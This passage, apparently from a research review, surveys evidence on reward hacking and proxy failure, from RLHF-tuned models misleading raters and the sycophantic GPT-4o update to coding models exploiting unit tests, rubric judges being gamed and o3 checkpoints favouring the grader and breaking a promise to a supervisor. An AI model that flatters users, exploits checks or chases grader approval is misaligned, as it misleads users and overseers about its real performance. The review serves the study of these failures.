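In the first setting, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes both times, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs, so they hadn't become careless. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often.

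The reading results have a serious weakness, however. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the model received only the opening of each story during tuning. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the limit was 482. By their estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models didn't receive the story, so they could score only how convincing an argument sounded.

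Chandna and colleagues then repeated the tuning with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they kept the newer model but again withheld information, accuracy stayed close to chance. They tested only this one setting and didn't repeat the human study. Wen and colleagues told them that limited information was part of the design, because real raters can't check long texts either.

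The critique makes the reading experiment weak evidence that optimization destroys a good proxy. Wen and colleagues did show that people can come to approve more wrong answers after tuning. But the score was computed without the story, so it had little connection with the right answer even before anyone optimized it.

The programming result is more robust, although the same code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs. Here the proxy did contain information about correctness. Its verdicts also correlated with the raters' verdicts (0.59) nearly as closely as two raters' verdicts did with each other (0.63), but the raters' verdicts had a correlation of only 0.49 with the truth. Making a proxy match human judgement more closely can therefore mean copying people's errors.

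Raters could miss errors because they relied on a few simple tests. Before tuning, a wrong program typically failed the rater's first test, but afterwards it could pass all three to five. In one example, the tuned model's program passed 27% of the full test set and the original model's passed 58%, but only the tuned model's program passed every test the rater tried. The tuned models' programs were also harder to read, so raters depended even more on those tests.

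### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar gap appeared in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

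OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed its use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

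OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well.

The user trial was unlikely to catch this problem. OpenAI's trials rely on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the new reward also came from thumbs ratings. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in such a trial. Experiments where the proxy and the judge share flaws have the same weakness, except that here both came from users.

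OpenAI says it expected the update to be "fairly subtle", but gives no figure for how much it changed the training or the weights of the different signals. The episode shows that a change developers consider small can have a large effect on behaviour, but it isn't evidence of a threshold of optimization pressure, because OpenAI changed the proxy itself and hasn't said whether it also optimized harder.

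### How much of the curve human verdicts reveal

Of these studies, only Stiennon and colleagues' sweep clearly covers both sides of a peak. It rules out a continued gain or a lasting plateau for that reward model. It is harder to tell whether the decline was smooth, because each point is a separately trained model. Preference lagged behind the prediction before the two moved in opposite directions, which is some evidence that the decline was gradual.

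Wen and colleagues measured human verdicts only before and after tuning. Their results show whether correctness ended above or below its starting level, but not whether it rose and fell back in between. The evidence from the GPT-4o episode also covers only two versions of a product, with no measurements at intermediate settings.

Testing more levels of optimization pressure takes many human comparisons because people's preferences are noisy. Suppose people prefer one model's answers to a fixed set of references 60% of the time, and a more heavily tuned model's answers 55% of the time. For that gap to equal two standard errors, each model needs nearly 800 independent comparisons. A curve with ten levels of pressure would need about 8,000, and a dip of two or three points between neighbouring levels could still easily be noise.

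## Reinforcement learning in simulated environments

In a simulation, researchers write the target as a formula and compute it for any policy (the rule an agent uses to choose its actions), so they don't need people or a second model to judge the results. The formula may not capture what anyone would want in real traffic or a real epidemic, but researchers can measure exactly how far the proxy departs from the target.

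### Nine faulty proxies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments: road traffic, an epidemic, a diabetic patient's blood glucose and an Atari video game. They trained neural networks of different sizes to maximize each proxy and tracked the true reward. With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward. Four of those declines were phase transitions, in which the true reward fell sharply at a threshold and the agent began to behave differently.

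In one of the four, the agent controls a car trying to join a highway from an on-ramp, and a model of human driving controls the other cars. The true goal is a short average commute, and the proxy is a high average speed. Agents with smaller networks merge, while those with larger networks stop the car on the ramp and leave it there.

A car can sometimes raise the average speed, which is the proxy, by staying parked instead of merging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nineteen cars drive along the highway at 25 metres per second when nobody joins. If a twentieth car merges at 20 metres per second and slows the others to 23, the average across all twenty cars is 22.85. If it stays parked, the average is 23.75, about 4% higher, but its passengers never arrive. Parking gives the higher average whenever merging would slow the other cars by more than about 1.05 metres per second.

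Pan and colleagues designed these proxies to have faults, so five failures out of nine isn't an estimate of how often proxies fail in general.

### Does the sharpness come from model size?

Pan and colleagues mostly varied optimization pressure by changing the size of the network. A larger network is a new agent, trained from scratch, that may be able to carry out strategies a smaller one can't. The language-model experiments instead optimized a single agent further.

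They also had few points on each curve. In a related test of detecting bad policies automatically, they labelled only 10 to 23 trained policies per case. With so few points, the change in behaviour is better evidence of a break than the shape of the curve, because a car that never leaves the ramp is doing something different from merging, not merging slightly worse.

Pan and colleagues also varied how long the agent trained, how finely it could control its actions and how noisy its observations were. With one of the Atari proxies, the true reward fell as training went on, so a decline doesn't require a larger network.

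Larger or more capable models do not always do worse. *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding agents had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and hidden tests. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 32-billion-parameter model with an improved reward had the lowest rate of reward hacking, 11.9%. However, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that in one environment, coding models began to hack above a certain size.

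Laidlaw and colleagues ran experiments that help separate the sharpness from network size. They reran Pan and colleagues' traffic, epidemic and glucose simulators, keeping the network size fixed in each and training five agents per setting. They varied the weight of a penalty for deviating from the base policy, so a lighter penalty means more optimization pressure. In their glucose simulator, the target is the patient's health and the proxy favours saving money on insulin, whereas Pan and colleagues used cost as the target and health risk as the proxy.

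The table gives the median true reward, in thousands, for agents trained with a penalty on the KL divergence between their distribution of situations and actions and the base policy's.

| Setting | Traffic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Best penalty tested | −1.25 | −48.9 |
| About half the best penalty | −53.4 | −61.9 |
| One tenth | −58.9 | −181.6 |
| One hundredth | −61.2 | −577.1 |
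| No penalty | −57.4 | −599.0 |

In the traffic simulator, halving the penalty from its best setting changes the agent's performance from clearly better than the base policy to more than twenty times worse. In the glucose simulator, a similar reduction still leaves the patient better off than under the base policy, and the rest of the decline is spread over a hundredfold range of penalties. Pan and colleagues also found a decline without a sharp transition for glucose. The epidemic simulator resembles traffic, with the median falling from −11.9 at one setting to −29.4 at the next lighter one (the base policy scores −12.3), although its results varied much more between runs.

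The traffic collapse can therefore happen without a change in network size. But the penalty is also an imperfect measure of optimization pressure, because a small reduction can let an agent move far from its base policy. In OpenAI's summarization project, halving the penalty increased this distance fivefold.

Near the threshold, more pressure seems to raise the chance of a collapse, while each run either collapses or stays healthy. In traffic, with the penalty at about half its best value, the five runs had a standard deviation of 23.8, roughly what four collapsed runs and one healthy run would produce. With another kind of penalty, one setting had a median of −1.35 and a standard deviation of 30.3, which fits three healthy runs and two collapsed ones. An average over many runs would therefore decline more gradually than any single run, and one good run near the threshold is weak evidence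 that the next run with the same settings will go well.

### Correlation as a warning sign

Pan and colleagues tested whether the correlation between the proxy and the true reward could reveal these failures. They measured it across 30 simulated runs, once for an early checkpoint (a copy of the agent saved early in training) and once for the fully trained agent. In most cases where the true reward fell, the correlation stayed positive. The exception was the highway merge, where it was negative.

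This test can miss a failure because runs of the same policy differ only by chance. If a virus spreads widely in one run, that run will probably score badly on both the proxy and the target, whatever the policy. The correlation then reflects how chance affects the two scores under one policy, and it may not hold once optimization replaces that policy. Thirty runs also give only a rough estimate, since a measured correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.07 to 0.60.

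Laidlaw and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and target over individual situations and actions under the base policy, not over whole runs. The correlation was positive in all three simulators they took from Pan and colleagues, yet optimizing the proxy without a penalty left the target far below its starting level in each. They had tuned the training settings to ensure this happened, so their results show that a correlated proxy can fail badly, but not how often it does.

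A follow-up by Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, considers every target that has a given correlation with the proxy under the base policy. Such a target can take arbitrarily low values in situations that the base policy never reaches.

Small changes in an agent's actions can lead to such situations. In the glucose simulator, Laidlaw and colleagues found a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy but drove the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range, because the effects of the small changes accumulated over time.

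### Thousands of random decision problems

Hand-built cases can't show how common a decline is. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead generated many small decision problems, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, branching trees, and random networks of up to 512 states.

For each problem, they drew two reward functions at random and used one as the target. They then blended the two in ten different proportions to make proxies at increasing distances from the target. For each proxy, they computed the agent's behaviour at 27 levels of optimization pressure, from nearly random to nearly optimal. This sweep is much finer than the one over network sizes.

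The experiment produced 30,400 data points, and in 19.3% of them the target rose and then fell as optimization pressure increased. In the other 80.7%, the target was never higher at an intermediate pressure than at the highest pressure tested, so optimizing less would not have improved it.

The drops were also mostly small. Karwowski and colleagues counted a fall of any size from the peak. In follow-up experiments on random networks, the loss between the peak and full optimization averaged roughly 1% to 3% of the distance between the worst and best possible policies, including the many cases with no loss. Their measure also tracks only whether performance on the true goal rose or fell, not how high it was.

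Proxies further from the target produced larger drops and earlier peaks. Agents that gave more weight to the distant future also lost slightly more. The number of states made no measurable difference.

### The geometry of a decline

Karwowski and colleagues explain these results by treating policies as points in space. Suppose a cleaning robot divides its time equally between a kitchen and a study, and on each visit it either cleans or waits. Let x be the share of kitchen visits on which it cleans, and y the same share for the study. Every policy is then a point (x, y) in a square. The corners are the policies that involve no chance, such as always cleaning the kitchen and never the study (x = 1, y = 0).

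Larger problems need more dimensions, so the square becomes a solid with flat faces. A point's coordinates record how often the agent takes each action in each situation, with later events counting for less. The corners are still policies that never choose actions at random.

An agent's total reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. A reward function therefore defines a direction in this space, and total reward rises at a constant rate along it. Suppose the robot's dust sensor gives a proxy reward of 2x + y, but the owner doesn't want the papers in the study disturbed and values the result at 2x − y. The angle between the two directions is 53°.

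A robot that acts at random starts in the middle of the square, where the target is 0.5. The proxy rises fastest when the robot moves in the proxy's direction, adding two units of x for every unit of y. Because the angle between the proxy's direction and the target's is less than 90°, the target rises too, reaching 1.25 at x = 1 and y = 0.75.

At that point the path hits the edge of the square, because the robot already cleans the kitchen on every visit. The robot can still raise the proxy by cleaning the study more often, which moves the path along the edge, but this lowers the target. At the corner, where the robot always cleans both rooms, the proxy reaches its maximum of 3 and the target has fallen to 1.

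Hitting an edge doesn't always make the target fall. If the owner valued the result at 2x + 0.5y, the target would keep rising to the corner. The target can fall along an edge only if the angle between proxy and target is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to the edge, which is 27° here. A proxy close to the target is therefore safer. In larger problems, the path turns many times as it meets new faces. The proxy rises more slowly after each turn because the path is closer to perpendicular to the proxy's direction. Later turns are therefore more likely than earlier ones to make the target fall.

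The robot's target falls by 0.25, or 8% of its range from −1 to 2. Real training methods make the turn less sharp. One of the two that Karwowski and colleagues used gives the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably and gradually withdraws it. With that method, the robot's target would peak at about 1.09, and the drop would shrink to 3% of the range. Karwowski and colleagues also use the geometry to derive a rule for stopping early.

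### How the optimum can jump to another corner

The robot's path turns abruptly even though its target changes continuously. A tiny change can have a large effect when two corners have almost the same proxy score.

Suppose the sensor hardly registers dust from the study, so the proxy is 2x + 0.01y. Always cleaning both rooms then scores 2.01, and always cleaning only the kitchen scores 2.00. A robot that gets within 1% of the maximum proxy score could do almost anything in the study, so the target could be anywhere from about 1 to 2. A robot that also gains the last half a percent will always clean the study, which makes the target 1. A little more optimization can therefore move the robot from one side of the square to the other.

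A small change in the proxy can do the same. If the weight on the study were −0.01 instead of 0.01, the best policy would be to leave the study alone, and the target would be 2.

*Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool, has a similar case where an agent moves around a grid with pits. Once the reward for falling into a pit exceeds 7.774, the optimal policy is to head for the nearest one. With a reward of 5, agents also went into the pit, but only because they hadn't trained enough to find the better route. So the same behaviour can come from optimizing a bad proxy too much or a harmless one too little.

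A larger network can change the solid by making new policies available. If a new corner scores even slightly higher on the proxy than the old optimum, the optimum moves there, however far away it is and however low it scores on the true goal. This is a plausible explanation for the highway merge. In the invented example, parking on the ramp beats merging by only 4% on the proxy, so a network has to be fairly good at optimizing before the difference affects which policy it learns.

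In theory, there is a single best compromise between the proxy and a penalty like the one in the table, and it should shift smoothly as the penalty weakens. But the traffic runs split into healthy and collapsed ones, which suggests that training doesn't reliably reach that compromise and instead settles on one behaviour or the other.

### Random rewards and designed proxies

The 19.3% figure depends on how Karwowski and colleagues generated their proxies. Blends closer to the target would have lowered it, and more distant ones would probably have raised it. Their two reward functions also share a template, which rewards finishing and gives a penalty or nothing in most other states. Even the most distant proxy therefore tends to reward finishing, as the target does, which probably makes drops rarer and smaller.

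Proxies designed by people have different errors from randomly generated ones. Designers leave out something that is hard to measure, such as the political damage from a lockdown in the epidemic simulator, or substitute a convenient quantity, such as speed for commuting time. They also tend to choose proxies that work under the behaviour they are used to, so their errors are likely to be small in familiar situations and large in unfamiliar ones, where a strong optimizer may go. Random errors have no such pattern, and the random problems have no equivalent of ordinary human behaviour because the agent starts out acting at random.

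These differences make designed proxies more likely to look sound at first and then fail badly, though we can't tell from them how often that happens. The finding that the number of states didn't matter may also not hold for designed proxies, because adding states to a random network doesn't create elaborate strategies like blocking a ramp to speed up a highway.

Among experiments on designed proxies, Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty experiments come closest to varying optimization pressure as finely as Karwowski and colleagues did. But the penalty experiments cover only a few environments, chosen because the proxies were already known to fail there. A better estimate would need proxies that people designed in good faith, without knowing in advance which would fail.

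## Coding and reasoning models trained on automatic checks

Developers who train coding and reasoning models usually design their proxies in good faith. The proxy is often a program, such as a set of unit tests that runs the model's code or a checker that compares its final answer on a maths problem with the known answer. Researchers call training on these scores *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). In the common version, the model writes several answers to each problem, the program scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely.

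RLVR looks harder to hack than training on human approval because a program can't be flattered, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that automatic checks are narrow. A checker that reads only the final answer gives the same score to a valid proof and to a made-up argument that reaches the correct answer. Unit tests try only some inputs, so code can pass them without doing its job. An *exploit* is any way of passing the check without doing the task.

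Measuring exploits requires a second, stricter check that doesn't affect training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), for example, a leaky evaluator supplies the reward for 500 training steps while a strict one checks the same programs. The difference between the two pass rates is roughly the share of programs that pass by exploiting the leaky evaluator.

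### How a rare exploit takes off

Training can only reinforce an exploit that the model has already tried. If an exploit turns up in one answer in a thousand, a group of 8 answers has a 0.8% chance of containing it, and a group of 64 has a 6% chance. *SimHack* (2026), a study of when detectable hacking begins in coding models, found that it can begin earlier when models make more attempts per problem.

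How fast the exploit then spreads depends on how much more reward it gets than other answers. In the simplest model, borrowed from population genetics, each training step multiplies the exploit's odds (its share of answers divided by the share of all others) by a constant. If the constant is 1.05, the exploit takes about 97 steps to grow from 0.1% of answers to 10%, and only 90 more to reach 90%. Someone who inspects 300 answers at a time will usually see no exploits at the start, then a steep climb. An apparent jump can therefore occur even when the training pressure has been constant from the first step.

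The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives this kind of model some support. Combining a behaviour's starting prevalence with its advantage under the reward gave more accurate predictions of how behaviours changed during reinforcement learning. A related equation, with one constant fitted on a single run, predicted reward gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

An exploit has a larger advantage on harder problems. If honest attempts solve a problem 90% of the time, an exploit that always passes earns only 0.1 more reward per attempt on average, but if they solve it 5% of the time, the exploit earns 0.95 more. This may explain why, in *SimHack*'s experiments, hacking began earlier when training went from easy problems to hard ones than under many other orderings. That ordering puts the hard problems late in training, when correct answers are too rare to earn nearly as much reward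 as an exploit. Better orderings substantially delayed hacking and improved the model's performance.

There may be a real threshold as well. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studied agents in a small artificial world that had to overcome an existing habit and learn to switch to a new action after failing. Agents kept the habit below a threshold, but above it they discovered the switch and applied it under every rule they faced, because success under any one rule strengthened the same shared mechanism. The switch was a useful skill rather than an exploit, and the researchers couldn't yet run the test on a real pretrained model. But if exploits also share a mechanism, they should appear on many kinds of task at about the same time.

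*Countdown-Code* (2026) suggests that hacking learned in one environment can carry over to another. After three open models trained in an environment with an exploitable check, they also hacked more on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems, using a different kind of exploit. The rate rose from 4% to 41% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another. For the third, it rose from 3% after preliminary fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning, which the paper interprets as a sign that reinforcement learning triggered the hacking. But the model was already hacking at a 3% rate, so reinforcement learning could have simply increased an existing behaviour.

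### Rubrics scored by a model

No program can check an answer to an open-ended medical question. For tasks like this, developers write a *rubric* for each question, which is a weighted list of criteria. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria it marks as met.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed curves. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical or science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, three frontier models from different companies judged the same answers against the same rubrics. The researchers then took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited since the last checkpoint and computed the share, by weight, that all three frontier models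 rejected.

| Judge and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Newly credited criteria that the panel rejected | Change in overall quality, judged without the rubric (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, medical | 83% | 39%, rising to 65% | −2.26 |
| Weak, science | 76% | 63%, rising to 75% | −1.65 |
| Strong, medical | 92% | 15–21%, no trend | −0.95 |
| Strong, science | 92% | 19–28%, no trend | −0.31 |

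With the weak judge, the rejected share rose and then levelled off. Training produced more mistakes, such as the judge crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, but the mix of mistakes barely changed. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters followed the same pattern. The failure was gradual, without the new kinds of behaviour that marked the sharp breaks in simulated environments.

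The starting point probably explains much of the difference from a rare coding exploit. At the first checkpoint, 39% of the new medical credits were already wrong, so training could reinforce existing errors without the model first having to discover an exploit.

Scores on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, rose and then fell smoothly under the weak judge, peaking at step 200 and losing a quarter of their gain by step 450. Under the strong judge, they were still rising when training ended.

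The last column of the table gives less reason to trust the strong judge. Frontier models given the rubric preferred the trained model's medical answers to the untrained model's on 86% of questions, but without the rubric they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. HealthBench has a milder form of this imbalance (76% against 23%), so the rise in its scores isn't enough to tell whether the answers improved.

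The second set of judges may have exaggerated the decline. A judge that penalizes length too heavily will mark answers down further as they grow, and these answers grew a great deal. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which compares a training judge with a stronger one every 20 steps, argues that bias can't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise, because it shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount. That is true of a fixed bias, but a length bias has a larger effect on longer answers. It could explain some of the measured decline, though probably not all, since the number of incorrect claims in the answers also rose. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each setting only once.

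Whether a model counts as reward hacking also depends on the definition. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and defines reward hacking as an increase in the average bias. By that definition, a model can be reward hacking while its answers improve.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a sign that the reference panel's score is peaking which doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were when the prompt contained only the question. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric without being given it. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the reference panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising to the end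 or very close to it.

### Later versions of o3 sided more with the grader

A model can also learn a more general strategy than any single exploit, by working out what its grader rewards and doing that. This is hard to detect because such a model behaves well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour. To detect it, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what models believed about the grader in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

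The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, took checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, which aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of a checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, news articles and similar documents. In one copy's documents, the grader favoured one Python coding style and users favoured the alternative. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were swapped. The difference between the copies' code measures how strongly the model follows the grader over users.

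The method had to set two authorities against each other to work. In earlier trials with only one authority, models assumed that the others would agree with it, so the researchers couldn't tell whom a model had learned to please. With two opposed authorities, the method gave the right answer for three test models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership.

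The grader's influence on the model trended upward from early to late checkpoints, on average across 14 coding evaluations. In comparisons between two authorities, neither of which was the grader, the results stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The largest effect came from a task the model could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, told that the grader rewards honesty |
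|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief grew from 16 percentage points to 78, but with only two checkpoints we can't tell whether the growth was gradual or abrupt. The coding trend covers more of the run, but it averages 14 evaluations and three features of coding style, and its strength varied between evaluations. This averaging can hide abrupt changes, as averaging across runs in the traffic simulator would.

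Counting explicit mentions of the grader would have missed most of this. In both checkpoints, 30% to 32% of transcripts on the researchers' reward-seeking tests contained reasoning about the grader.

The result may not hold for every model. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports that the effect did not appear in an attempted replication on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. One guess is that Olmo had too little reinforcement learning to form the habit.

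### Which traits spread

No reward in o3's training needs to have mentioned the grader for this habit to grow. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived how any trait changes over one training step. Let s measure the trait in an answer (1 if present, 0 if not), and let ω be the factor by which the step multiplies that answer's probability. The new average of the trait is the old average of ωs. Since ω itself averages 1, the change is

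change in trait = Cov(ω, s).

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology. A trait spreads if training tends to make the answers that show it more likely, whether or not the trait helped those answers score well.

When training covers many kinds of task, the habit of asking what the grader wants can earn reward on all of them, while a trick that works on one puzzle helps only on that puzzle. *Physics of RL*, an essay with a toy model of this process, finds that the rarer the habit is at the start, the more varied the training must be before it dominates. With less variety than that, task-specific skills dominate. The result assumes that thinking about reward helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The model also assumes that getting better at a task never helps reward-seeking, which its author considers unrealistic.

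Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training pipelines. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Developers add new kinds of task partly to keep models from relying on narrow tricks, but if the prediction is right, this would also strengthen reward-seeking.

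### Right on most tasks, exploited on some

Automatic checks track real ability well enough that models trained on them have become far better at mathematics and programming. This would not have happened if the models had passed the checks mostly by finding exploits. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, found that one model's optimized score rose from 58.9% to 80.2% during reinforcement learning. That score subtracts penalties for faults such as repeated tool calls. Without the penalties, the task score rose from 69.3% to 80.3%, so about half the apparent gain came from solving more tasks and the rest from incurring fewer penalties.

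A more capable model can still cheat more. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the testing organization METR, which detected a higher cheating rate in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same setup.

Training can raise a model's overall true success rate even as the model learns to exploit some checks, because a check may be sound on most tasks and exploitable on a few. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 tasks, 50 of which have a faulty check, and solves 60% of each kind at the start. After training, it solves 80% of the tasks with sound checks. On the 50 with faulty checks, it passes every time by exploiting the check, and its true success rate falls from 60% to zero. Across all 1,000 tasks, the pass rate is now 81% and the true success rate has risen from 60% to 76%. Passing and truly succeeding still have a correlation of 0.86.

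In the terms used for the restaurant ratings, the level is positive overall and sharply negative on those 50 tasks. Whether that trade is acceptable depends on which tasks they are, and they are probably not a random sample. Exploits raise the score most where honest attempts usually fail, so they will probably be concentrated on the hardest problems, where people are also least able to notice a wrong answer.

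Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic also found distinct internal representations for more and less hackable environments in Claude Fable 5, and that the distinction grew over training. A model that exploits only flawed checks will look fine on any test that consists mostly of sound ones.

A model can learn to follow a cue that is often right, even when the reward itself has no fault. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model on four-option arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestion was right at least half the time in training, the models followed almost every suggestion in a later test where all the suggestions were wrong. A test with the same mix of suggestions as training would make this habit look like skill at arithmetic, because following suggestions that are right 90% of the time scores 90%.

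## Machine-learning benchmarks reused for years

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with known answers, which researchers use to compare models. The score is a proxy for how well a model would do on new questions of the same kind or, more ambitiously, for how useful it would be. The optimization pressure comes from thousands of research teams, who try ideas, keep the ones that raise the score and build on each other's published results. Each new model therefore depends partly on how earlier models did on the same questions. Critics have long argued that researchers would end up fitting their models to the test, according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

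A score can rise faster than the ability it stands for in three ways:

- Tuning to the test: developers choose among models by their scores, and so also select for luck on those particular questions.
- Training on the items: the questions or answers get into the training data, and the model remembers answers instead of working them out. Researchers call this *contamination*.
- Too narrow a test: the score is accurate for the questions asked, but they cover only part of what people care about.

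New questions of the same kind can expose tuning and contamination. They can't expose narrowness, because they would be just as narrow.

### How fast repeated testing could mislead

Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and a competitor guesses at random. The average score is 50%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. If the competitor makes 1,000 submissions and keeps the best, the competitor will score about 51.6%, but only 50% on new questions.

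The competitor can do much better by using the scores to build another submission. About 500 of the guesses will have scored above 50%, by 0.4 points on average. If the competitor answers each question with the majority answer from those 500, their small advantages add up, and the new submission scores about 57% without any predictive ability. With 4,000 submissions, the same method would score about 64%, while the best single guess would stay below 52%.

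*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) gives general rates for the largest gap between test accuracy and true accuracy. If developers fix k models before seeing any scores on a test of n questions, the gap is on the order of √(log k / n). If they choose models based on earlier scores, which statisticians call *adaptive* testing, the gap can grow as fast as √(k/n).

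The two rates differ greatly for ImageNet, a benchmark in which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Its usual test set has 50,000 images. Mania and colleagues calculated that developers could test 257,397 typical models fixed in advance and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. At the adaptive rate, ignoring constants, 500 tests could produce an error of ten percentage points.

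### Two image benchmarks, rebuilt

By 2019, researchers had spent almost ten years using test results on ImageNet and a smaller image benchmark, CIFAR-10, to guide their next models. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both, with 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10. They drew the images from the original sources and repeated the original labelling process. They then used the new sets to test models from about a decade of research.

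Accuracy on the new tests was 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet, a drop equal to about five years of progress on ImageNet. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better models generally lost less. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with 1.69 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.11 on the new ImageNet test. If developers had mainly been fitting their models to the old images, each extra point on the old test should have gone with less than one extra point on the new one.

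A slope above 1 is less impressive than it looks, though, because scores near 100% are squeezed together and a harder test spreads them out. Recht and colleagues found that the accuracies fit a straight line better after conversion to positions on a normal curve, where 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The last column of the table shows this conversion for four of their models.

| Model | Old test | New test | Drop in points | Drop in standard deviations |
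|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 0.45 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 0.36 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (an early neural network) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 0.31 |

On this scale, the best CIFAR-10 model lost the same amount as the much weaker random-features model, so there is no sign that years of tuning widened the gap. On ImageNet, the best model lost slightly more than AlexNet. The difference amounts to about 1.5 percentage points of accuracy and could come from overfitting or from the choice of images.

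Accuracy on the new ImageNet test depends heavily on which images are chosen. Recht and colleagues asked online workers to pick out the photographs that showed a given category, recorded how many workers selected each one, and made three versions of the test from the same pool. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on one version, 3.2 points lower on another and 2.1 points higher on the third, which used the photographs that workers selected most often. A slight difference in how people filtered the images could therefore explain the whole drop.

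This experiment could not have detected overfitting that inflated every model's score by the same amount, because the ranking and the slope would not have changed. Ruling that out requires a second test set exactly as hard as the first.

### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, usually splits each competition's test data at random into two parts. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the competition, but they see their scores on the private part, which decide the winner, only at the end. *The Ladder* (2015), an early paper on making leaderboards reliable, noted many complaints on Kaggle's forums that public scores were inflated.

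Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), checked 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In 33 of the 34 scored by plain accuracy, private accuracy rose almost point for point with public accuracy. The exception had a flawed split. The average difference between the two scores was mostly within two points and was positive about as often as negative, as chance would produce. The five competitions with larger gaps were the one with the flawed split and four with very little test data, such as a public test with 90 examples or recordings from only seven people.

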